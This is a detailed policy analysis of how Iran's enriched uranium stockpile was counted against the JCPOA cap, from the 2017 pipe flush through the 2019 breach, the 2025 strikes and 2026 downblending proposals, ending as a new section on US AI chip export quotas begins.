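The enrichment of the 100 kg in the pipes falls to the natural level of 0.71% when F, the depleted uranium fed in, reaches about 210 kg. The 210 kg that came out still averages about 1.7%, because the first of it was close to 3.67%. Diluting it to the natural level takes roughly another 510 kg of depleted uranium, for a total of 720 kg, the same as downblending 100 kg of LEU in a tank. Because flushing alone leaves the output enriched, the decision required Iran to dilute it as well as flush the pipes.

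In a real plant, depleted uranium does not mix perfectly with the LEU left inside. It can flow past a crust on a tank wall or powder in a dead end and come out at natural level, while the LEU in those places stays as enriched as before. The IAEA's test applied to the output, which is a good guide to what remains only if the material mixes well.

Albright, in *Comment on New Joint Commission Decision to Address Iran's Hold Up Material*, inferred from the decision's wording that its drafters did not expect good mixing. Once low-enriched uranium (LEU) has thoroughly blended with depleted uranium, no chemical process can separate them, so Iran would have to re-enrich the mixture in centrifuges and a ban on recovery plants would be pointless. He suspected that Iran might be able to find and pick out surviving "chunks" of LEU.

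Albright's inference is reasonable, although the drafters may have copied the ban from the decision on waste or included it as a precaution. It matters more how much LEU survived, which inspectors could have checked by comparing the uranium-235 that went into the pipes with the uranium-235 that came out. The original 99.9 kg contained at most 3.7 kg of uranium-235, and about 3 kg of that should have left the equipment if the flush worked. The IAEA reported in June 2017 that Iran had met the conditions, but it did not publish the quantities outsiders would need to make this comparison. Even so, some of the LEU must have mixed, and any surviving pockets would be smaller and harder to collect than the original hold-up.

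Albright also asked why the decision provided for future use of the plant, and was concerned that Iran might restart it. But under the deal, Iran was expected to make some fuel at home one day, which would require powder. Letting Iran reuse the procedure carried little risk, because each new batch of uranium left in the pipes would have to be flushed out under inspection in the same way before it stopped counting toward the cap.

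Despite his doubts, Albright considered the decision better than the exemption for waste, because Iran had not had to downblend the waste. He guessed that someone in the talks had objected to leaving LEU in a form that Iran could recover chemically, and had insisted on diluting it, even imperfectly. If so, the objection led to a much better rule, because Iran now had to dilute the uranium as well as promise not to build a recovery plant.

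### The count before and after

Iran started the flush on 31 January 2017, and the IAEA verified by 27 May that it was complete, four days before the 120-day grace period ended. On 27 May the agency also verified that Iran had downblended the 35.7 kg recovered the year before. If Iran had done neither, the count would have returned to about 215 kg of uranium at the end of the grace period, putting Iran over the cap.

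The IAEA first broke the total down by form in February 2017 and did so again in August. All figures below are uranium mass.

| Date in 2017 | UF6 | Oxide | Fuel assemblies and rods | Hold-up still counted | Scrap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 February | 53.6 kg | 35.9 kg | 9.7 kg | 1.2 kg | 1.3 kg | 101.7 kg |
| 27 May | 66.7 kg | 0.9 kg | 9.7 kg | 1.2 kg | 1.3 kg | 79.8 kg |
| 21 August | 77.8 kg | 1.0 kg | 5.5 kg | 0.3 kg | 3.8 kg | 88.4 kg |

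Reuters reported the February figure under the headline *Iran's Enriched Uranium Stock Halves After Flirting with Limit* (Murphy, 2017). The count had halved, but on 18 February the flush had been running for less than three weeks, and Iran may still have had much of the 99.9 kg as LEU. Albright and Stricker objected that Iran held more than twice the reported total, and called the IAEA's wording "convoluted, and potentially deceptive". "Deceptive" is unfair, because the agency had disclosed the 99.9 kg two paragraphs earlier. But anyone who read only the total would have thought the uranium was gone, when it had only been excluded from the count. By the end of May the count more closely matched what was in the plant, apart from any LEU that remained after the flush.

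The further fall to 79.8 kg came from downblending the recovered oxide. Iran had plenty of room under the cap by then and did not need to do it. Albright and Stricker (2017), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Sixth Iran Nuclear Deal Report*, thought the Trump administration's tougher approach probably deserved some of the credit. That is possible, but under Obama, Western officials had already begun seeking a sharp cut in the stock, and Iran may also have found it convenient to dilute the oxide while the rest of the work was under way.

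### Iran's account of the outcome

Western diplomats presented the January decision as a cut. They told the Journal that Iran had agreed to steps that would push its stock far below the cap. The Carnegie Endowment's *Iran Agrees to Take Steps to Reduce Enriched Uranium Stockpile* (2017) reproduced the story. A digest by Donovan, Bucala and colleagues at the American Enterprise Institute added that the IAEA had earlier warned Iran it risked exceeding the cap.

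Abbas Araghchi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, denied the Journal's report the same day. The material flushed from the pipes would be exempt from the 300 kg limit, he explained, and as a result Iran would be able to enrich more. (Tasnim, which carried his remarks, wrongly placed the plant at Natanz.)

Removing the 99.9 kg from the count lowered the total, as the diplomats said, and gave Iran room to make an equal amount of new LEU, as Araghchi said. The effect on breakout time depended on whether Iran used that room. The hold-up was equivalent to about 148 kg of UF6. By the formulas used earlier, losing that much LEU would lengthen a breakout by around five weeks if Iran could otherwise have recovered all of it. Producing the same amount again as clean gas would eliminate the added time. Norman's officials promised a longer breakout time only "for a while".

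The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation told ISNA that the Joint Commission's members had agreed Iran could import 130 tons of natural uranium, according to the Financial Tribune. The IAEA verified the arrival of 125.4 tonnes on 8 February. The import gave Iran something else to announce at home, which may have made the clean-out easier to accept, though Albright and Stricker describe the uranium as Russia's payment for Iranian heavy water stored in Oman.

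Iran used little of its new room under the cap. Its stock of UF6 grew by only about 4 kg of uranium a month between February and August 2017, about 6% of what Albright had expected Natanz to produce. Yet Albright and Stricker noticed that Iran was replacing broken centrifuges at three to five times the rate they would expect from so little LEU production. They took this as a sign that most of the machines were still enriching depleted uranium to natural level, as Albright had reported in 2016. This is weak evidence, because centrifuges also wear out with age.

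The total had reached 96.7 kg by 5 November 2017, according to the Gulf Times' *Iran sticks to key limits of nuclear deal*. It then rose by about 4 kg a month on average, to the 174.1 kg the IAEA counted on 20 May 2019. At that pace, Iran would have reached the cap in about seven more months.

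## Crossing the cap in July 2019

On 20 May 2019, Iran's stockpile was 28.7 kg of uranium below the cap. At the pace of the previous three months, Iran would have reached the cap in eight to nine months. It took six weeks because Iran had decided to cross the limit, as it had announced in advance.

### The end of the uranium swap

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, and American sanctions on nuclear cooperation with Iran returned that November. The State Department issued waivers so that other countries could keep helping Iran carry out the deal, including one for exchanging Iran's surplus enriched uranium for natural uranium. Christopher Ford, a senior State Department official, later explained in a briefing published by The Iran Primer that this swap let Iran keep producing low-enriched uranium without exceeding its cap.

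On 3 May 2019 the U.S. State Department ended that waiver and another for storing heavy water abroad. Its fact sheet, *Advancing the Maximum Pressure Campaign by Restricting Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2019), warned that anyone involved in a swap would risk sanctions, because Washington would not accept actions that supported enrichment. It also demanded that Iran "be strictly held to current nuclear limits".

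The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the U.S. Moves on JCPOA Nonproliferation Project Waivers* noted that Iran could still meet that demand by downblending its surplus or making less, and that the deal did not require anyone to buy its uranium. Even so, the association thought Washington was trying to provoke Iran into a breach. Axios' *U.S. renews some nuclear waivers for Iran, breaking from hard line* (2019), a commentary more favourable to pressure, described the change as leaving Iran worse off if it overproduced. It expressed concern that renewing the other five waivers would make Washington appear to lack resolve.

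The State Department had blocked swaps, the only outlet that gave Iran anything in return for its surplus enriched uranium, but this did not force Iran over the cap that summer. Iran does not seem to have depended on swaps to stay below it. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Announces Countermoves on Nuclear Deal* (2019) inferred from Iran's production record that the country was either downblending or running fewer centrifuges than the deal allowed. If Iran had continued this way, it would have stayed under the cap until early 2020.

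### Countdown to 300 kg

Iran announced its response on 8 May in the Supreme National Security Council's *SNSC in a Statement Addressing Nuclear Deal Parties* (2019). It said it no longer considered itself bound by the limits on enriched uranium and heavy water, and gave the remaining participants 60 days to restore the benefits it expected, especially in banking and oil sales. If they did, Iran would return to its commitments. Otherwise, it would also drop the ceiling on enrichment and stop modernising the Arak reactor.

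Twelve days later Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman of Iran's atomic energy organisation, told reporters visiting Natanz that Iran could now produce 3.67% uranium four times as fast. IRNA's *Iran’s 3.67% Uranium Production Capacity Grows Four Times* (2019) reported that he expected Iran to pass 300 kg within weeks. According to Israel Hayom's *Iran claims it quadrupled production of enriched uranium* (2019), he said Iran had increased production because the United States had ended the swap with Russia. The increase makes sense only as retaliation, since a country that wants to stay under a limit needs to produce less after losing an outlet for its surplus.

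On 17 June Kamalvandi said Iran would cross the limit on 27 June (Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, *Countdown Has Started*, 2019).

The IAEA's measurements support his claim of faster production. Between mid-February and 20 May the stock had grown from 163.8 to 174.1 kg of uranium, or between 3 and 4 kg a month. Over the next six weeks it grew by about 22 kg a month, more than six times as fast. This exceeds the fourfold increase Kamalvandi announced, but his figure was for production, not the size of the stock. Iran may have been downblending some of its earlier output, which would have slowed the stock's earlier growth. It also seems to have raised production again in June, according to a Fars News Agency report that Baghishov relayed for Trend, an Azerbaijani outlet.

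Iran did this without adding centrifuges. In its 31 May report, the IAEA again found no more than 5,060 installed at the main Natanz plant. Iran must therefore have had a lot of unused capacity, which fits Albright's earlier account of machines enriching depleted uranium only to the natural level. Even the new rate was a third of the 100 kg of UF6 a month (67.6 kg of uranium) that he had expected from full production.

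At a steady 22 kg a month, Iran would have reached the cap on about 28 June, a day after Kamalvandi's date. The Joint Commission met on 28 June and asked experts to look for ways to export Iran's LEU and heavy water. World Nuclear News' *Joint Commission discusses practical solutions to Iran deal* reports that Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said the aim was to make exports possible despite American sanctions. By then Iran needed a buyer within days to stay under the cap.

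Iran had also renounced the 130-tonne limit on heavy water, but Kamalvandi said in June that Iran did not aim to exceed it, and the stock stayed below the limit until November.

### An excess of 2.2 kg

On 1 July 2019 the IAEA verified that Iran had 205.0 kg of uranium enriched up to 3.67%, which was 2.2 kg, or about 1.1%, over the cap of 202.8 kg. Iran had produced the excess in roughly three days.

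By the earlier formulas, this much extra LEU shortens breakout by less than a day. The Arms Control Association's *With Further Nuclear Moves, Iran Seeks to Leverage Promised Sanctions Relief* also judged that a slight excess did not significantly reduce a breakout time of 12 months or more. It described Iran's actions as "a calibrated effort to secure economic relief" rather than a race for a bomb.

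The breach mattered much more as a signal that Iran would stop observing the deal's limits one at a time, on a timetable, until it got something in return. Exceeding the cap by 2 kg showed this as well as exceeding it by 200 kg would have. The smaller excess was also easier to reverse and gave the Europeans less reason to bring back their own sanctions.

Nobody seriously disputed the measurement. In July 2019, 184.1 kg of the 205.0 kg was UF6, which inspectors can weigh in its cylinders. The amounts in oxides, fuel and scrap had not changed since May, so all the growth had been in UF6. A similar margin had left outsiders unsure in February 2017, when half of Iran's LEU was stuck in the powder plant.

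The participants had also settled what to count. The IAEA based its total on the deal and on the Joint Commission's decisions of January 2016, December 2016 and January 2017. Under other rules, the same uranium could have put Iran on either side of the cap:

| Counting rule | Uranium on 1 July 2019 | Compared with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| The IAEA's count | 205.0 kg | 2.2 kg over |
| The same, without scrap | 198.8 kg | 4.0 kg under |
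| UF6 only | 184.1 kg | 18.7 kg under |
| The IAEA's count plus the 99.9 kg excluded in 2017 | 304.9 kg | 102.1 kg over |

(The last row assumes that Iran had never flushed the powder plant and had still produced as much new LEU.)

Iran could have denied the breach by arguing that its 6.2 kg of liquid and solid scrap was unrecoverable. The Joint Commission had accepted that argument for other leftovers, and excluding the scrap would have brought the total back under the cap. But Iran wanted the breach to be public, and its foreign minister confirmed it himself, so the episode was an easy test of the counting rule. The rule was still useful because governments that disagreed about almost everything else could agree on the amount and argue about who was to blame.

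Russia and China blamed American sanctions. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, complained that the sanctions had stopped anyone from buying the surplus, which was true, but he ignored the option of downblending it. The White House replied that letting Iran enrich uranium at all had been a mistake, and the United States called a special meeting of the IAEA's board for 10 July. The Arms Control Association pointed out that exceeding the cap did not violate Iran's safeguards agreement and that the board had no authority to rule on breaches of the deal. The Joint Commission could take up a breach, but the United States had given up its seat there.

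### Iran's legal argument and the European reply

Iran described its steps as "reducing commitments" rather than violating the deal, and relied on two paragraphs of the main text. Paragraph 26 records that Iran would treat the return of nuclear-related sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". Paragraph 36 lets a participant do the same over another's "significant non-performance", but only after a dispute procedure has failed to resolve the matter.

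That procedure starts with a referral to the Joint Commission, which has 15 days to settle the complaint. Foreign ministers then have another 15 days, and a three-member advisory board can give a non-binding opinion alongside the ministers' review or instead of it. The Commission then has five more days to consider that opinion. A participant that is still dissatisfied can notify the UN Security Council, and the old UN sanctions then return unless the Council votes within 30 days to keep them lifted.

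The day after the IAEA's report, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the EU's diplomatic service urged Iran to reverse its decision and said that their commitment to the deal depended on "full compliance by Iran" (E3 and EEAS, 2019). Their statement did not address paragraph 26 or 36. They addressed paragraph 36 in January 2020, saying that Iran had never triggered the dispute mechanism, as reported in Agence Europe's *Germany, France and United Kingdom trigger dispute resolution mechanism of nuclear agreement*.

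The Europeans had the stronger argument about paragraph 36, because its time limits run only from a formal referral, and holding meetings about a problem does not count as one. Iran had pointed out in May 2019 that the Joint Commission had met four times in the past year, twice at the level of foreign ministers, and that the other participants had promised practical solutions.

Paragraph 26 gave Iran a stronger case, because it does not mention a procedure and the sanctions had plainly returned. The Europeans had called sanctions relief an essential part of the deal. But the paragraph records what Iran said it would do, which is not quite the same as the other parties agreeing that Iran could do it. It also does not specify how far Iran could go in response. A 2.2 kg excess was easy to defend as a partial and reversible answer to the loss of oil revenue. The argument became harder to accept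 as the excess grew, because repeated partial reductions would eventually leave no commitments in place.

### From 205 kg to more than nine tonnes

Iran exceeded the 3.67% enrichment ceiling a week after it exceeded the cap. The IAEA (2019) verified this on 8 July, and Iran put the level at about 4.5%. Erästö recounts in *Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* that Iran abandoned the limits on centrifuge research in September and resumed enrichment at Fordow in November.

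The stock reached 372.3 kg of uranium in November 2019, equivalent to about 550 kg of UF6. In 2015 an official from the six powers could not imagine Iran reaching 400 to 500 kg without sanctions returning. The United States had reimposed its sanctions before the breach, for other reasons, but UN sanctions had not returned. The Europeans referred Iran to the Joint Commission on 14 January 2020, after Iran announced that it would no longer limit its centrifuges either. They wrote in a statement published by the German Federal Foreign Office that Iran's actions had left them no choice.

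The IAEA kept reporting a total for comparison with the cap. All the figures below are uranium mass.

| Date | Total enriched uranium | Multiple of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2019 | 205.0 kg | 1.01 |
| August 2019 | 241.6 kg | 1.2 |
| November 2019 | 372.3 kg | 1.8 |
| 19 February 2020 | 1,020.9 kg | 5 |
| 20 May 2020 | 1,571.6 kg | 8 |
| 16 February 2021 | 2,967.8 kg | 15 |
| 22 May 2021 | 3,241.0 kg (estimate) | 16 |
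| 30 August 2021 | 2,441.3 kg (estimate) | 12 |
| 13 May 2023 | 4,744.5 kg (estimate) | 23 |
| 17 May 2025 | 9,247.6 kg (estimate) | 46 |

By February 2020 Iran's stockpile had passed roughly 840 kg of uranium, the amount needed for one bomb if all of it were enriched to 3.67%. DW's *Iran stockpiled uranium at nearly 8 times the limit* (2020) reported the total for May 2020. That total included only uranium the IAEA knew about, and the agency was already complaining that Iran had refused it access to two sites where it suspected nuclear material had been used or stored.

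Multiples of the cap became a poor guide to the danger once Iran enriched further. The E3 (2021) protested when Iran began enriching up to 20% at Fordow on 4 January 2021, a step they said had "no credible civil justification". Iran began enriching up to 60% that April. Counting by mass alone had been reasonable only while the 3.67% ceiling held. By the mass balance used earlier, with tails at the natural level, about 42 kg of uranium at 60% is enough for one bomb, a twentieth of the amount needed at 3.67%. A stock of 202.8 kg at 60% would match the old cap exactly and contain enough for nearly five bombs.

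The total can fall while the danger rises. If Iran turned 30 kg of uranium at 3.67% into 1 kg at 90%, the other 29 kg would come out as natural uranium and drop out of the count. In the summer of 2021 the total fell by 800 kg, but over the same three months Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% grew from 2.4 to 10 kg, and its stock enriched to 20% grew from 62.8 to 84.3 kg. Anyone tracking only how many times over the cap Iran was would have thought it was moving back towards compliance.

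The IAEA avoided this problem by also listing the uranium by enrichment level and chemical form. In May 2025 it reported 408.6 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, all in the form of UF6. This was only 4% of the total mass, but enough for nearly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. About 5,500 kg of uranium enriched to up to 5%, also in the form of UF6, could have yielded roughly the same amount of weapon-grade uranium, but only with far more enrichment work.

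The table starts giving estimates because on 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the deal's additional monitoring measures. Inspectors still visited the declared plants under Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement, but they had lost the daily access and some of the monitoring data that had let them follow production closely. Iran was still clearly over the cap, since no plausible error could explain the gap between the first estimate of 3,241 kg and the 202.8 kg the deal allowed. The exact size of the stock was less certain. An error of 6% in that first estimate would have been almost as large as the whole permitted stock, though inspectors could correct their figures when they next measured the uranium at the plants. They could still do so in May 2025, a few weeks before the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites.

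## Uranium that inspectors could not count after June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and IAEA inspectors stopped work the same day. The United States bombed three of the sites on 22 June, two days before the attacks ended. That September the IAEA published an estimate of Iran's stock as of 13 June, with all figures given as uranium mass.

| Material | 13 June 2025 | Change since 17 May |
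|---|---|---|
| UF6 enriched up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg | +169.7 kg |
| UF6 enriched up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | +515.6 kg |
| UF6 enriched up to 20% | 184.1 kg | −90.4 kg |
| UF6 enriched up to 60% | 440.9 kg | +32.3 kg |
| Other chemical forms | 834.4 kg | none known |
| Total | 9,874.9 kg | +627.3 kg |

The total was almost 49 times the old cap. By the mass balance used earlier, the uranium at 60% was enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

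### How the IAEA built the estimate

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of uranium on 13 June. It started from its figure for 17 May, which was itself partly an estimate, and adjusted it for the next four weeks using information from Iran, inspectors' checks up to 12 June and each plant's past output. Inspectors had visited Fordow on 10 June and the pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June, but had not been inside the main Natanz plant since 27 May.

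The most sensitive figure, the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, involved little guesswork. The IAEA had verified 432.9 kg of it, and the other 8 kg was about a week's production. A uranium-235 balance gives a further check. The stock near 20% shrank because Iran was feeding it back into centrifuges to make 60% uranium. The net loss of 90.4 kg contained at most 18.1 kg of uranium-235, but the 32.3 kg of new 60% uranium contained about 19.4 kg. Iran must have used some other feed as well, perhaps 20% uranium that it made and consumed within the four weeks. If the plant records showed no such feed, inspectors would know that one of the figures was wrong.

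An estimate like this goes out of date quickly. At the production rate of those four weeks, another year would have doubled the stock enriched to 60%, while a direct hit on a storage area could have destroyed much of it. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iranian officials say the country has stopped enriching because its plants were damaged, which is plausible but which inspectors cannot check.

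### Losing continuity of knowledge

Inspectors measure a cylinder once, seal it and often leave a camera running, so that they don't have to weigh every cylinder on every visit. The measurement stands for as long as the seal and the recording are intact. If inspectors cannot check either, they know only what the cylinder used to contain. In September 2025 the IAEA reported that it had lost this continuity of knowledge for Iran's low-enriched and highly enriched uranium.

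Iran may also have moved some of the uranium. On the day of the first strikes, Abbas Araghchi, by then foreign minister, wrote to the agency that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". The agency replied that Iran had to declare any transfer.

The IAEA does not expect to restore its records of how many centrifuges Iran has made, but it has not given up on accounting for the uranium, probably because its uranium records are more recent. Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, notes that the agency has an accurate count of tagged cylinders from just before the strikes, sorted by quantity and enrichment. By contrast, Iran has kept inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops since February 2021.

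The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of HEU within a month, so its checks were overdue by mid-July 2025. In June 2026 the IAEA told its members that it could provide no information on the stock's "current size, composition or whereabouts". It repeated its estimate dated 13 June 2025.

Nobody has inspected Iran's fourth enrichment plant, a new one at Isfahan. Iran told the agency about it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing stopped them. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains uranium. If the plant is working, both the size of the stock and its enrichment could have changed.

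### What a new count would take

A new count would start with a declaration from Iran. Iran's safeguards agreement requires it to file a special report "without delay" after any incident that may have caused a loss of nuclear material. The agency has asked for such reports on low-enriched and highly enriched uranium so that it can compare them with its records from before the strikes.

Inspectors would then need to get into the sites, which may contain unexploded bombs. Leaked UF6 reacts with moisture in the air to form uranyl fluoride and hydrogen fluoride, which is highly toxic and corrosive. Rauf describes the usual cylinder for HEU as about a metre long and 12 cm across, and thinks 16 or more could hold all of Iran's 60% uranium. If there are only 16, each contains about 28 kg of uranium, and two missing cylinders would hold enough for a bomb.

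Inspectors would check the tag on each cylinder they find, weigh it and subtract its empty weight. They would also have to sample the contents, because a cylinder of natural UF6 weighs almost the same as a cylinder of UF6 enriched to 60%.

The hardest part would be accounting for uranium that had leaked from its cylinders. Suppose inspectors recover 400 kg of the 440.9 kg in intact cylinders and estimate from samples of rubble and soil that another 25 kg leaked out. That leaves 15.9 kg unexplained, more than a third of what one bomb needs. It might have washed away, someone might have taken it, or the estimate for the rubble might be wrong. Measuring uranium in rubble is much less accurate than weighing a cylinder, so some gap would probably remain even if Iran cooperated fully.

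Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, proposes that agency teams help Iran recover and catalogue the material, sorting it by composition and enrichment. He expects doubts about Iran's declarations to persist, but thinks the agency can cope with them. His proposal is sensible because inspectors who watch the excavation can see which cylinders were already broken when Iran reached them. If they arrived afterwards, they would have to rely on Iran's account.

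### Whether the cap still exists

France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the deal's dispute procedure to restore the old UN sanctions, which took effect again on 28 September 2025. On 18 October Iran told the United Nations that Resolution 2231, which had endorsed the deal, had expired that day and that all nuclear-related sanctions had ended with it.

The dispute is over whether the European move was valid. If it was, the earlier resolutions came back into force three weeks before Resolution 2231 was due to expire; otherwise, the sanctions lapsed on the expiry date. The IAEA's board has adopted the European view. In November 2025 it asked for reports on six earlier resolutions, and on 10 June 2026 it stressed Iran's duty under one of them to suspend enrichment (IAEA, 2026).

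Iran's position may be less settled than its October letter suggests. On 17 June 2026 President Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum of understanding to end a new war between their countries. The United States promised in it to terminate all sanctions on Iran, including UN sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*. That promise would be unnecessary if the UN sanctions had already ended, though Iran may have wanted to remove any doubt.

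The 300 kg cap no longer operates in practice, and neither side's argument would do much to restore it. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran stopped carrying out its commitments altogether in February 2021, and Rauf calls the deal "now-defunct". A literal reader could still say that the cap survives, because under Annex I it would run until January 2031 and nothing in that annex makes it lapse when Resolution 2231 expires.

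The restored resolutions would also change what inspectors have to count. Inspectors used to measure Iran's total stock of enriched uranium against the 300 kg cap, so 200 kg was acceptable. If Iran has a duty to suspend enrichment, they need to know whether it has made any more, because even one new kilogram would be a breach. They cannot determine the total or any new production without access.

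### Access after the strikes

In August 2025 Iran offered to report on its damaged sites within a month of agreeing on new terms, and to negotiate further cooperation afterwards, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). On 9 September Araghchi and the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, signed an agreement in Cairo that covered all declared sites and material but set no deadline for the report. By 12 November the IAEA had inspected the Bushehr power reactor and four undamaged facilities in Tehran, but none of the bombed ones. Iran ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the board passed its resolution.

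On 27 February 2026 the agency reported for the first time where some of Iran's most highly enriched uranium had been stored. It was in an underground area at Isfahan, according to *Iran stored highly enriched uranium at underground site, IAEA report says*, a Reuters story carried by The Financial Express. Satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance, and the agency had asked on 6 February to check the uranium inside. Iran replied that the site had been "subjected to illegal military attacks".

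The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February. Satellite images from March showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main Natanz plant and severe damage to the heavy water plant. In early June inspectors returned to Bushehr, but to no other site. On 24 June, a week after the memorandum, Grossi said inspections were "going to happen", as Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026) reported.

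In September the United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom told the board that Iran had allowed no access to any nuclear facility since the board's June meeting. Their statement, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), introduced a resolution to report Iran's non-compliance to the Security Council. At an October Council meeting, Grossi urged Iran to grant immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

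On 13 November the agency told its members in a confidential report that it was "increasingly concerned" about the uninspected Isfahan plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The report added that Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. Six days later the same four governments again demanded access in a statement, which Israel National News covered in *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026).

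By then the large-scale fighting had mostly stopped, but there was no settlement. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, denied that any talks were taking place, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026).

### What each proposal would count

The June memorandum is the only proposal that both governments have signed. In paragraph 8, as printed in Axios' *Full text of U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026), they agree to decide what happens to Iran's "stockpiled enriched material" by a method still to be negotiated, with "down-blending on site under the supervision of the IAEA" as the minimum. Read literally, "stockpiled enriched material" covers LEU as well as the 60% uranium. The sentence does not set a target enrichment or limit how much material may remain. According to Antiwar.com's *MoU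 Released by the US Says Enriched Uranium Will Be Downblended*, Iran had offered before the war to dilute its 60% uranium, and Washington had now dropped its demand to remove the material.

The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* suggested digging up the HEU under IAEA supervision and diluting it to below 5% inside Iran. Stricker, a critic of the 2016 exemptions, objected in Fortune (2026) that dilution is reversible. She saw no reason for this extra step unless Washington meant to let Iran keep the stock.

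Both have a point. Diluting 440.9 kg from 60% to 5% with natural uranium would produce about 6,100 kg, 30 times the old cap. That would still be enough for about ten bombs, because dilution removes none of the uranium-235. But by the earlier formulas, each bomb would take about ten times as much enrichment work as one made from 60% uranium. The extra work would be a large obstacle while Iran's known enrichment plants are in ruins, and a smaller one as Iran rebuilt them. Diluting to the natural level would be a more thorough solution, but it would take about 64 tonnes of depleted uranium at 0.3%.

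In October, proposals to export the uranium resurfaced. Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Vice President JD Vance had dropped the demand for zero enrichment or was describing a first step. If the cuts Vance urged were to include the stock, someone would first have to establish its size. At the end of the month, the news agency ANI (2026) reported a draft framework under which Iran would send its HEU to an agreed third country. The Free Press Journal's *US-Iran Peace Deal Framework Proposes Uranium Transfer, Strait Of Hormuz Reopening* reported that the alternative was to dilute it.

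That draft would leave out most of the uranium. Iran's LEU in the form of UF6 came to 8,415.5 kg in the last estimate, and the part enriched up to 5% could yield about ten bombs if enriched further. The wording might also cause a dispute over the 184.1 kg enriched "up to 20%", since HEU begins at exactly 20%. A kilogram at 19.9% would be exempt even though it is almost as useful to a bomb-maker as one at 20%.

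Iran rejected the idea within days. On 11 November Rezaei promised that Iran would "not remove a single atom" of enriched material, and said it had told Russia so. He added that Iran plans to use the material in nuclear-powered ships and submarines, according to Dmitry Tserkovny (2026) in the Russian magazine *Profil*. On 21 November the foreign ministry repeated that the uranium would not leave "under any circumstances" and said it was premature to discuss specifics before negotiations began, RT's *Irán* (2026) reported. The 2015 sale to Russia shows that export can work, but Iran had agreed to that sale and inspectors knew what was being shipped.

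| Proposal | Uranium covered | What Iran would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum, 17 June 2026 | All "stockpiled enriched material", if read literally | Possibly all of it, in diluted form |
| Arms Control Association, June 2026 | HEU | About 6,100 kg at just under 5% from the 60% stock, and its existing LEU |
| Draft framework, October 2026 | HEU | Its existing LEU, and the diluted HEU if it chose dilution |
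| Iran's position, November 2026 | None | Everything |

The submarine plan could create another exemption. The standard safeguards agreement lets a country withdraw nuclear material from inspection for military uses other than explosives, such as naval propulsion, once it has made arrangements with the IAEA. Uranium set aside as submarine fuel could therefore go uncounted while it was still in Iran and highly enriched.

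### Buried uranium

Most of those who have taken a public position think the uranium still exists. Grossi told a Russian state outlet in July 2026 that he believed it was still at Iran's nuclear sites (Sputnik's *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026)). The Arms Control Association thinks most of the uranium enriched to 60% is intact but out of reach underground. Albright's Institute for Science and International Security (2026) calls the stock "unaccounted-for", which leaves open how much survived.

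Iran told the agency in February 2026 that the attacks had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Iran could make this argument against inspection even if every cylinder were undamaged. Rezaei's plan to use the uranium as ship fuel would make little sense if Iran thought it had lost the material.

The IAEA has not reduced its figure for Iran's uranium stockpile to account for the bombing. In January 2026 it warned Iran that without reports and access it could not rule out that declared material had been diverted. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, noted that the agency could not draw a safeguards conclusion for 2025 about material at several of the sites.

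Some of this uranium could arguably be written off. Excavation would be slow and dangerous, and satellites can watch a blocked tunnel. If UF6 has leaked into rubble, Iran may never be able to prove how much it lost. If 50 kg of missing uranium still counted under a cap as low as the old one, it would permanently use up a quarter of the allowance.

In 2016, the Joint Commission called some waste unrecoverable because Iran could reach it easily but would have needed a chemical plant to extract the uranium. That reason does not apply to an intact buried cylinder, which is hard to reach but holds UF6 that can go straight into a centrifuge once someone digs it out. Digging takes ordinary machinery, and the traffic at Isfahan shows that vehicles could get close to at least one entrance.

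Intact cylinders should therefore count in full, however deeply they are buried. Uranium that has leaked into rubble is much more like the waste of 2016, and Iran could reasonably ask to remove it from the count once inspectors had measured it. Any remaining gap should be listed separately, with a margin of error, because a single total would hide it. Even generous write-offs would not have brought Iran back under 300 kg, because that would have required the bombs to destroy 98% of the stock.

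## Counting AI chips under the US export quotas of January 2025

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports of sensitive technology, limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could import. Its rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), came closer than any earlier law to a national stockpile cap on computing power, and the bureau had to decide which chips counted toward the total. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, shortly before companies had to comply, so nobody tested the counting rules in practice.

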